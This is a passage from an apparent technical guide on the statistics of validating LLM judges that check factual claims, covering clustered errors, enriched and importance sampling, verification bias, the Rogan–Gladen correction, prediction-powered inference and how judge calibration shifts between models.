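Because McNemar's test uses only the claims on which the judges disagree, the researchers can run both judges on 6,200 unlabelled claims and ask people to label only those disagreements. In the example, the judges would disagree on about 20 of the 124 errors. If they also disagree on 6% of the error-free claims, people would need to label about 385 claims instead of 6,200. The result would show which judge catches more errors, but not how many errors either judge misses, since nobody would have checked the claims that both judges pass.

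Comparing two judges on a small set requires the same care with intervals as validating one judge. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between two models on the same questions were too narrow when the set was small. A Bayesian analysis also gives a direct probability that one judge is better. If the new judge wins three of four disagreements, and every possible winning rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is the better judge is 81%. The exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.63 for the same four disagreements. Both results are consistent with a slight lead that could easily be luck.

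### Claims from the same response

The calculations so far treat every error as independent evidence, but errors in the same response are often related. For example, a response may give a wrong date and repeat it twice, and a judge that accepts the date once will probably accept it each time. The three errors then provide little more information about the judge than one would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For clusters of *m* items each,

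design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if items in the same cluster are no more alike than items in different clusters and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

For sensitivity, *m* is the number of errors per faulty response, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's success on one error and its success on another in the same response. Suppose the 62 errors come in pairs from 31 responses and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 1.5, so the errors give as much information as about 41 independent ones, and the half-width grows from 10 points to about 12. If the errors came in groups of five, the design effect would be 3, and they would give as much information as about 21 independent ones.

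Real values of ρ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on two public benchmarks. The first consists of school mathematics problems made from templates, with many variants per template. A language model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The estimate of ρ was 0.74.

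On the second benchmark, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. A judge's misses probably behave more like the mathematics variants when they involve repeated statements of one wrong fact, and more like the coding tasks when they involve unrelated facts in one response.

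A validation set that draws on few responses cannot repair the problem by itself. A common remedy resamples whole clusters instead of single items, but with ten templates Qiu found that the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. With tasks from a single repository, none of them did, because there was no variation between repositories to resample. It worked better to estimate ρ from earlier data and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the clustered designs to between 93% and 98%. (This was for scores from single attempts. For the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, the widened intervals were still too narrow.)

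Spreading the labels over more responses avoids most of the loss. The 3,100 claims in the table could be 20 claims from each of 155 responses or one claim from each of 3,100. One claim per response makes the errors nearly independent but takes more time per claim, since a labeller who has found and read the sources for one claim can often check nearby claims quickly. A few claims per response is probably a reasonable compromise.

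### Labelling more of what the judge flags

When errors are rare, random sampling spends most of the labeling budget on error-free claims. To find more errors, researchers can build an enriched sample by labeling a large share of the claims the judge flagged and a small share of the rest. They then reweight the results to match the original mix of flagged and unflagged claims.

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 claims, 200 of them wrong. The judge flags 650 claims, of which 160 are wrong and 490 are correct. It passes the other 9,350, including 40 that are wrong. The researchers can have humans label at most 1,000 claims, and they choose 300 flagged and 700 unflagged claims at random.

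On average they will find 74 errors among the flagged claims and three among the unflagged ones. Each flagged claim in the sample stands for 650/300, or about 2.2 claims, and each unflagged one for 9,350/700, or about 13.4. The estimate is therefore 160 errors caught and 40 missed, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%.

The design found 77 errors in 1,000 labels, compared with about 20 for a random sample. But nearly all of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the three errors the judge missed. The table shows what happens if the researchers find more or fewer of these by chance, with the flagged part of the sample held at its average.

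| Missed errors found | Chance | Estimated errors missed | Estimated sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 14% | 13 | 92% |
| 2 | 23% | 27 | 86% |
| 3 | 23% | 40 | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 53 | 75% |
| 5 | 10% | 67 | 71% |
| 6 or more | 8% | 80 or more | 67% or less |

About a quarter of the time, the sensitivity estimate from the enriched sample will be 92% or higher, or 67% or lower. Its standard error is about 9 points, compared with about 8.5 points for 1,000 claims chosen at random from the same 10,000. The enriched sample measures sensitivity slightly less precisely because it includes only 700 unflagged claims, with three missed errors among them, while a random sample would include about 935, with four.

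Labeling 300 flagged claims instead of 65 does cut the standard error of the precision estimate, from about 5 points to 2.5. Developers should label flagged claims if they mainly want to know how many flags are false alarms, but should put most of the labels on claims the judge passed if they want to know what it misses.

Lawyers searching large archives for evidence face the same problem, since they need to know what share of the relevant documents a search has found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied how to estimate that share from samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents. With 5,000 labels, using 20% on retrieved documents and 80% on unretrieved ones gave close to the narrowest confidence interval for searches of widely varying quality. In the example with 10,000 claims, the same split would lower the standard error only from 9 to about 8.4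 points.

Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own searches gain by keeping the sample of unretrieved documents small, because a small sample may contain no relevant ones and make the search look perfect. Developers who validate their own judges have the same incentive. Reporting an interval remedies this, but the usual normal interval is again too narrow. In simulations modelled on legal searches, it contained the true share 86% of the time, while a Bayesian method that allows for sampling from a finite collection reached the intended 95%. For the enriched sample above, with three missed errors found, a similar calculation gives an interval of roughly 60% to 93%.

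Reweighting magnifies labelling mistakes as well as sampling error. If a labeller wrongly marks one of the 700 unflagged claims as an error, the estimated number of missed errors rises by 13. Labellers will mark only a handful of the 700 as errors, so a second expert can check each of those.

Sampling by the judge's verdict saves many labels when the aim is to measure agreement. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues grouped a language model's judgements of search results by verdict. This cut the human labels needed for a precise estimate of Cohen's kappa or of the average disagreement by up to 85%. The method doesn't save labels when the aim is to measure sensitivity, because it samples each group in proportion to its size. In the example, a proportional sample of 1,000 claims would contain 935 unflagged claims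 and about four missed errors, the same as a random sample.

### Verification bias

Researchers who forget to reweight an enriched sample get badly wrong estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the labelled claims include 74 errors that the judge caught and three that it missed, so the unweighted sensitivity is 74/77, or 96%, while the true value is 80%. The unweighted specificity is 697/923, or about 76%, while the true value is 95%.

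Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive examination, as in cancer screening, where doctors mostly take biopsies from people with a positive result. Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983, and the reweighting above is an instance of it:

sensitivity = *F* × *a* / (*F* × *a* + *U* × *b*)

*F* and *U* are the total numbers of flagged and unflagged claims, *a* is the share of labelled flagged claims that contain an error, and *b* is the same share among the labelled unflagged claims.

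Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which correcting for verification bias reverses the conclusion. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. After correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

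The corrected figure is fragile for the same reason as the 80% in the enriched sample. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The test missed no cases among the women who had the definitive examination, but a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

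If the judge caught every error in the labelled sample, every bootstrap resample gives a sensitivity of 100%. The bootstrap interval therefore has zero width, even when the sample contains only a few errors and the estimate is uncertain.

The correction also assumes that the labelled claims resemble the unlabelled ones within both the flagged and unflagged groups. Random selection within each group guarantees this, but a convenience sample may be unrepresentative. For example, if a developer adds user-reported errors to the unflagged part of the sample, the sample will overstate how many errors the judge misses. It will still contain few subtle errors, because users report the errors they notice.

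Precision is more robust. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values (the medical term for precision and its counterpart for negative results) stay unbiased when selection depends only on the test result. In the example, 74 of the 300 labelled flagged claims are real errors, which gives the correct precision of about 25% without reweighting. Precision also becomes biased if labellers choose which flagged claims to check by how suspicious the claims look.

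### Finding the errors that the judge misses

To measure sensitivity with fewer labels, researchers need a way to find missed errors among the thousands of claims that the judge passes. The judge's verdict is the same for all of these claims, so researchers can't use it to find the errors. A second judge that works differently, for example by using another model or other evidence, might help.

In the same example, a second judge might flag 350 of the 9,350 claims that the first judge passed, including 30 of the 40 errors that the first judge missed. The researchers divide their 1,000 labels among 150 claims that the first judge flagged, all 350 that only the second flagged, and 500 of the 9,000 that both passed. Because they label all 350, they are certain to find those 30 errors, and the only missed errors they still have to estimate are the ten that both judges passed. The standard error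 of the first judge's sensitivity falls from about 9 points to 5.6.

The estimate is still somewhat fragile, because each labeled claim in the last group represents 18 claims. Finding no errors there gives an estimated sensitivity of 84%, finding one gives 77%, and finding two gives 71%. The gain also depends on the second judge being good at catching errors that the first one misses. If both judges miss the same subtle errors, all 40 stay among the claims that both passed, and the researchers have used 350 labels on false alarms.

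If people don't label any of the claims that both judges passed, the validation can't detect errors that both judges missed. A prostate cancer study had nearly the same problem. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Doctors recommended a biopsy to any man with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, one had a biopsy, and only because separate image-reading software had marked something on his MRI scan. The correction for three tests works like the one for a single test but treats each combination of results as a separate group, so the estimate for all 221 men came from that one biopsy. The corrected sensitivities were similar to the uncorrected ones, but this is weak reassurance because the study could hardly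 have detected a cancer that all three tests missed. Day and colleagues repeat the standard recommendation to examine a random share of the people who test negative.

Many judges also report a confidence or a score, which allows finer groups than a yes-or-no verdict. The scores need not be accurate as probabilities. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped language models' answers by the models' stated confidence, which was often far too high. They still got unbiased estimates of accuracy by sampling randomly within each group and weighting the groups by size. How they divided the labels among the groups mattered more. With 200 labels, the typical error for one model was 4.6 points when every group received the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when the number was proportional to group size. Equal numbers left the largest groups with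 too few labels, so each label in those groups stood for many answers.

Importance sampling dispenses with groups and gives every claim its own probability of selection. Claims that seem more likely to be informative get a higher probability, and each selected claim counts in inverse proportion to its probability, so a claim with a 1-in-20 chance of selection stands for 20. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed an adaptive version:

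1. Start with selection probabilities based on the scores of the system under test.
2. Draw a small batch of items and have people label them.
3. Use the labels to update the estimate of where the rare cases are.
4. Recalculate the probabilities, and draw the next batch.

The method was tested on seven datasets, mostly ones in which the class of interest was rare, and each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. In one dataset, where the task was to match product records from two shops, non-matching pairs outnumbered matching pairs by more than 1,000 to one. Random sampling and proportional sampling from groups had a mean squared error in the estimated F1 on that dataset at least ten times that of the importance-sampling methods. Random sampling was competitive on a dataset with equally common classes.

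Active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, also chooses items for labelling as it goes. It trains a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the system under test is likely to be wrong and concentrates the labels there. Choi and colleagues describe it as one of several methods that use predictions both to choose which items to label and to improve the final estimate.

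These adaptive methods work well when the scores help locate the errors. They may not do so for subtle errors, because a judge can give a subtly wrong claim the highest possible score. Suppose such a claim has a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection and the labellers draw it. It will count as 1,000 missed errors, and the estimated sensitivity in the example will fall from 80% to about 13%. Far more often, they won't draw any such claim, and the estimate will be too high. Setting a minimum selection probability limits how much a single claim can change the estimate. With a minimum of 1 in 50, no claim can count for more than 50, but this requires up to about 190 labels for the 9,350 claims that the judge passes.

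## Estimating a model's error rate with an imperfect judge

Most developers who validate a judge want to use it to measure a model's error rate. They run the judge on thousands of the model's claims and report the share it flags. When errors are rare, that share can be much higher than the true error rate. The example judge, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 6.5% of claims from a model that gets only 2% wrong. A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true error rate from the share flagged.

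### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The discussion of balanced accuracy gave a formula for *y*, the share of claims that a judge flags when the model's true error rate is *x*. Solving it for *x* gives

*x* = (*y* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator is the share of claims the judge flags minus the share it would flag if the model made no errors, here 5%. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, scales up this difference. For the example judge, *x* = (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%.

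The estimate is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. The table shows the corrected error rate for slightly different assumed values of those rates, with 6.5% of claims flagged in each case.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.96 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

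Changing the specificity by one point moves the estimate by about 1.3 points, while changing the sensitivity by ten points moves it by about 0.3. At a specificity of 0.93, the formula gives a negative error rate. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 98% of claims that are correct, while sensitivity applies only to the 2% that are wrong. A small mistake *d* in the specificity shifts the estimate by *d*(1 − *x*)/J, and the same mistake in the sensitivity shifts it by *dx*/J, which is 49 times smaller here.

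By the earlier sample-size calculation, estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,860 randomly sampled claims, and the corrected error rate could still be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.3%. Directly counting the errors that labellers find in those same claims gives the error rate to within about 0.6 points, less than half the margin of the corrected estimate.

### When the correction beats human labels alone

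Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected estimate and work out when it is worth having. (They treat "correct" as the positive class, so their sensitivity and specificity are swapped here.) The standard error is

(1/J) × √[*y*(1 − *y*)/*N* + (1 − *x*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *x*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁],

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, *N* is the number of claims the judge has checked, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of error-free and erroneous claims in the labelled set. Running the judge on more claims shrinks only the first term. To make the interval work better on small counts, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, make a similar adjustment to the flagged rate, and shift the centre slightly.

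Suppose the judge has checked 10,000 claims and people have labelled 1,000 others, finding 20 errors. The judge-based interval for the model's error rate runs from about 0.02% to 4.1%, and uncertainty about the judge's specificity accounts for 84% of the estimate's variance. Using the human labels alone gives a narrower Wilson interval, from 1.3% to 3.1%.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 on models whose accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to the intended 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies. But half of the 200 labels were always on wrong answers, even when the simulated model was nearly always right. A developer who labels a random sample of an accurate model's output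 won't have 100 labelled errors.

Lee and colleagues also recommend a way to split the labels. A pilot with about ten labelled items of each kind gives rough values for sensitivity and specificity, and the remaining labels then follow the ratio

error-free : errors = (1/*y* − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

For the example judge, the rule gives a split of about 7 correct claims to 1 error, or 122 errors in 1,000 labels. The rule uses the flagged rate as a stand-in for the error rate, which works badly when most flags are false alarms. With the true error rate of 2% in the variance formula, the best split is about 27 to 1, or 36 errors. The choice hardly matters, because both splits give a standard error within 4% of what a random sample gives. Collecting 122 errors would also require labelling about 6,100 random claims.

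A developer with a fixed number of human labels can use them either to calibrate the judge or to estimate the error rate directly. With large samples and unlimited free judge verdicts, the judge gives the more precise estimate only if

*x*(1 − *x*) > [(1 − *x*) Sp(1 − Sp) + *x* Se(1 − Se)] / J².

For the example judge, the left side is 0.020 and the right side 0.088, so the corrected estimate needs 4.5 times as many labels as a plain count. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must reach the following level before the correction pays:

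| True error rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 92.9% |
| 2% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 99.0% |

Lee and colleagues placed seven current judges on this scale using Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None met the condition there, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks measure how often people prefer a model's answers. These rates are usually much closer to 50% than factual error rates are, so a factuality judge will usually have to meet a higher threshold.

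### Testing whether the error rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a model's error rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It certifies the model only if the judge's flagged rate is low enough to rule out an error rate at or above the limit α:

1. People label a small random sample, which gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
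2. The developer converts the limit on errors into a limit on flags, (1 − specificity) + J × α.
3. The developer lowers that limit by 1.645 standard errors, for a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model at the limit. The standard error includes the uncertainty about the judge's two rates.
4. The judge checks a large sample, and the model passes if the flagged rate is below the lowered limit.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimate behind this test is the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and it has the same problem when errors are rare. Suppose the developer wants to show that the model's error rate is below 3%, using the same 10,000 judged claims and 1,000 labels as before. The limit on the share of claims flagged is 7.25%, lowered to 6.0% to allow for uncertainty. The judge flags 6.5% of claims, so the model fails the test, although its true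 error rate is 2%. The 1,000 labels, 20 of which are errors, would have been enough to certify the model without the judge.

If the developer had known the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the lowered limit would have been 6.8% and the model would have passed. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap" and prove that it never disappears with a finite labelled set. Prior knowledge, such as a trustworthy range for the judge's rates, can narrow it.

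They also derive the condition under which their test is more powerful than one that uses human labels alone. For a 2% error rate, a 3% limit and a sensitivity of 80%, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.5%. The required specificity changes if the model's error rate is close to the limit or far below it, but the condition becomes harder to meet as errors get rarer.

When errors are rare, the guarantee against wrongly certifying a model is weaker than Feng and colleagues' description suggests. They say it holds for finite samples, but their theorem bounds the risk at the chosen level plus terms that shrink with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of labelled errors. With 20 labelled errors, these terms may not be negligible. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds as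 a future improvement.

The main simulation of the Feng test used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. The test kept false certifications near 5% and did better than human labels alone when the judge was good. On real datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, it again did best with strong judges, and with classifiers that failed more often. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the Feng test, but the Feng test reports the judge's misses and false alarms separately, which helps a developer choose or repair a judge.

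### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures directly how far the judge's flagged rate is from the human error rate on a random sample:

1. The judge checks a large set of the model's claims. It flags 6.5%.
2. People label a random sample of claims from the same model, and the judge checks those too. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, people find errors in 20 and the judge flags 65.
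3. The judge's rate on this sample is therefore 4.5 points too high.
4. Subtracting 4.5 points from 6.5% gives an estimate of 2%.

PPI never divides by J, so a weak judge doesn't make the estimate unstable the way it does with Rogan–Gladen. But the correction in step 3 gets noisier the more often the judge and labellers disagree. The example judge disagrees with the labellers on 5.3% of claims, while only 2% contain errors, so the correction is noisier than a plain count of errors.

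A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = labelled error rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled set).

PPI++ is the same as ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and ignores the judge when λ = 0. The best λ here is about 0.24, which is the error rate among flagged claims (24.6%) minus the error rate among passed claims (0.4%). Suppose that, of the 1,000 labelled claims, 23 are errors and the judge flags 75. The judge flags 7.5% of the labelled sample but only 6.5% of the large set, so the labelled sample probably contains too many errors by chance, and PPI++ lowers the estimate from 2.3% to about 2.1%.

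The table compares the methods given 1,000 randomly sampled human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | 95% margin | Equivalent labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±0.87 points | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.84 points | 220 |
| PPI | ±1.40 points | 380 |
| PPI++ | ±0.79 points | 1,220 |

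Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and ignores how many errors the labellers found. They also describe a maximum-likelihood method that estimates sensitivity and specificity but uses that count as well. By their formula, it matches the precision of PPI++ in the example.

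A developer has to estimate λ from the labelled sample, and with only 20 errors that estimate is rough. The real gain from PPI++ is therefore probably a little less than the 22% in the table.

### The limit on label savings

How many labels a judge can save depends on how strongly its verdicts correlate with the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that with random labels and unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the number of labels by

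1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between verdict and label. For the example judge, ρ² is 0.18 and the factor is 1.22.

Their main result is that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the model is at its own task, ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. For a model with a 2% error rate, the best case under this condition is a judge that catches every error and raises one false alarm per error. This judge is wrong on 2% of claims, as often as the model, and increases the effective number of labels by a factor of 1.96. Replacing any of those false alarms with missed errors lowers the factor.

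The Rogan–Gladen estimator does worse under the same limit. When the items to label are chosen at random, its variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of a plain count of errors in the human labels, so it matches the count's precision only when ρ² reaches one half. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the estimator is no more precise than the plain count.

A judge can more than double the effective number of human labels only if its verdicts are more accurate than the model's claims. A weaker language model can meet this condition if web search or a source document makes it a more accurate grader. This is hard to achieve when errors are rare. For a model with a 2% error rate, the judge must be wrong on fewer than 2% of claims. OpenAI's grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, which would fall far short if the same rate held for ordinary output.

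Dorner and colleagues assume that human labels are yes-or-no and that the labelled responses are drawn at random from the same distribution as the judged ones. They prove a slightly weaker result for judges that give continuous scores. In their experiments on the question set MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, using a judge more than doubled the effective number of human labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

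Choi and colleagues found even smaller savings with newer models. They had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, and compared the Rogan–Gladen estimate with direct human labelling. Only 6 of the 56 pairs saved any labels, and no pair did on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama-3.1-8B, where direct labelling would take 1.45 times as many labels as calibrating the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as measuring GPT-5.5 directly. These figures are optimistic, because they assume judge verdicts are free and leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to label.

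### Planning human reviews and choosing what to review

Kim turns the same relationship into a planning formula. Let *n*\* be the number of human reviews a study would need without a judge, and *R*² the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. If the judge rates *N* items and people review *n* of them at random, the study is precise enough when

1/*n*\* = (1/*N*) × [1 + (*N*/*n* − 1)(1 − *R*²)].

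As *N* grows, the number of human reviews needed falls towards a minimum of *n*\*(1 − *R*²). With *n*\* = 200 and *R*² = 0.70, about 65 reviews are enough if the judge rates 2,000 items, and 100 are enough if it rates 400. With a weak judge, more ratings barely help. At *n*\* = 100 and *R*² = 0.1, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the reviews needed from 95 to 92.

To measure a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point, a developer needs about 3,010 human labels without a judge. The example judge, with an *R*² of 0.18, lowers this to about 2,470. The developer has to estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and a pilot with only a few errors could easily greatly overestimate it, leaving the main study with too few labels.

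Choosing which claims people review saves much more. The enriched sample described earlier had 300 flagged claims and 700 unflagged ones, and on average people found 74 and 3 errors in them. Weighting the two groups by size gives an error rate of

0.065 × 74/300 + 0.935 × 3/700 = 2.0%.

The margin is about ±0.55 points, which would take roughly 2,470 randomly drawn labels to match. The judge therefore more than doubles the effective number of labels, even though it is wrong far more often than the model. This is possible because the limit of two applies only to labels drawn at random. The error-rate estimate is also less fragile than the sensitivity estimate from the same sample. Finding six missed errors instead of three would lower the estimated sensitivity to 67% but raise the estimated error rate only to 2.4%.

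The general rule is to review claims at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, √(*e*(1 − *e*)), where *e* is the chance that the claim contains an error. The standard deviation is 0.43 for flagged claims and 0.065 for passed ones, so people should review flagged claims at about 6.6 times the rate of passed ones. Kim reports that dividing the reviews unequally saves much less, at most 12.9%, but that calculation assumes that human ratings vary equally in every group. When errors are rare, the ratings vary far more among flagged claims than among passed ones.

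A developer doesn't know these standard deviations in advance but can estimate them as the labels come in. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both propose designs that do this. A statistical model predicts each item's label from the judge's output, and the developer sends each item to a human reviewer with a known probability. The developer then corrects the average prediction using the difference between the human label and the prediction for each reviewed item, divided by that item's review probability. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the developer set the review probabilities.

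Both groups also account for developers who check the results repeatedly and stop once the interval looks narrow enough, which makes ordinary intervals unreliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of 3,000 items each and recalculated the interval after every item. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. Their sequential interval, which allows for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%, though it was wider.

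On Chatbot Arena, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. That interval is too wide to be useful for a model with a 2% error rate, and it is unclear how much of the reduction in labels would remain at a width of one point. Their method starts by labelling 30 randomly chosen examples, which at a 2% error rate will often include no errors to learn from.

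### When the judge behaves differently on the target

Every method that reuses labels assumes that something stays the same between the labelled set and the new outputs. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The error rate can change, so developers can calibrate a judge on a set with many errors and then use it on a model that makes few.

Ordinary PPI doesn't allow this. Suppose developers calibrate the example judge on a set in which half of the claims contain errors. The judge flags 42.5% of the claims, which is 7.5 points too few, so PPI adds 7.5 points to the 6.5% of the new model's claims that the judge flags. This gives an error rate of 14%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 2%. Lee and colleagues chose Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its higher variance.

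Its own assumption often fails too. Ameur and colleagues derived the resulting bias. If developers measured Se and Sp on the calibration set, but the true rates on the target are Se′ and Sp′, the corrected error rate will be off by

[*x*(Se′ − Se) + (1 − *x*)(Sp − Sp′)] / J,

where J comes from the calibration set. If specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.94 on the new model, a true error rate of 2% comes out as 3.3%. If sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50 instead, it comes out as 1.2%.

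The judge's sensitivity is particularly likely to fall when a new model makes fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones. Suppose an old and a new model both get 2% of claims wrong, but the judge catches 80% of the old model's errors and 50% of the new model's. If we correct both results using the 80% measured on the old model, the estimated error rates are 2% and 1.2%, so the new model seems to make 40% fewer errors even though it is no more accurate. Labeling more of the old model's output won't reveal the mistake.

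Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. If the judge has an 80% chance of catching an obvious error and a 40% chance of catching a subtle one, a majority of three independent runs catches about 90% of obvious errors and 35% of subtle ones, which widens the gap between them.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared calibration can badly distort a comparison between models on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of calibration labels for both models, Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The raw verdicts also put Gemma behind, but by only 13 points. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's,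 and dividing by a small J magnifies any calibration mismatch.

PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead, and most of its intervals excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference between the J values. But an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify using the same calibration for both models. On mathematics questions, the J values were statistically indistinguishable and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

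These examples contain many more errors than ordinary factual output, and the judges were weak. With a J of 0.75, the magnification is much smaller, but a half-point difference in specificity can still outweigh the true gap between two accurate models.

The judge's accuracy can also depend on features of the text that differ between models. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that graded AI agents on web-browsing tasks. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successful runs among the shortest third but only 18–48% among the longest third, which is a steep fall in specificity if failure is the positive class. Length may not be the cause of the fall, but the judges would have greatly underestimated the success rate of an agent that takes more steps.

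One possible remedy is to calibrate the judge separately for each kind of output. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, dividing agents' runs by length, type of task and number of tool calls gave 48 groups. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, 20% of the target runs fell in groups with fewer than five labelled successes or fewer than five labelled failures. The estimates were still off by an average of 7.7 points. Sending a random 12% of the target runs to human reviewers reduced the average error to about 2 points.

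In the main comparison of four simulated agents, a single Rogan–Gladen correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts, even though it used the judge's exact average rates. Human review of a random sample of each agent's own runs kept the bias below 0.3 points. However, this requires new human labels for every new model, which developers hope to avoid by using a judge.

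## How often human labellers miss subtle errors

The calculations so far treat human labels as correct, so an error that labellers miss counts as a correct claim. If a judge flags that error, it is scored as a false alarm, while missing it doesn't lower the judge's score. Several research groups have labelled the same texts more than once, using different people or methods, to measure how often labellers miss errors.

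### Three ways to label the same summaries

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three language models each summarise 32 short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit, which gave 96 summaries. Most of the stories fit on a page, so labellers could read them in full. A summary counted as faithful if it neither misrepresented the story nor added unsupported details.

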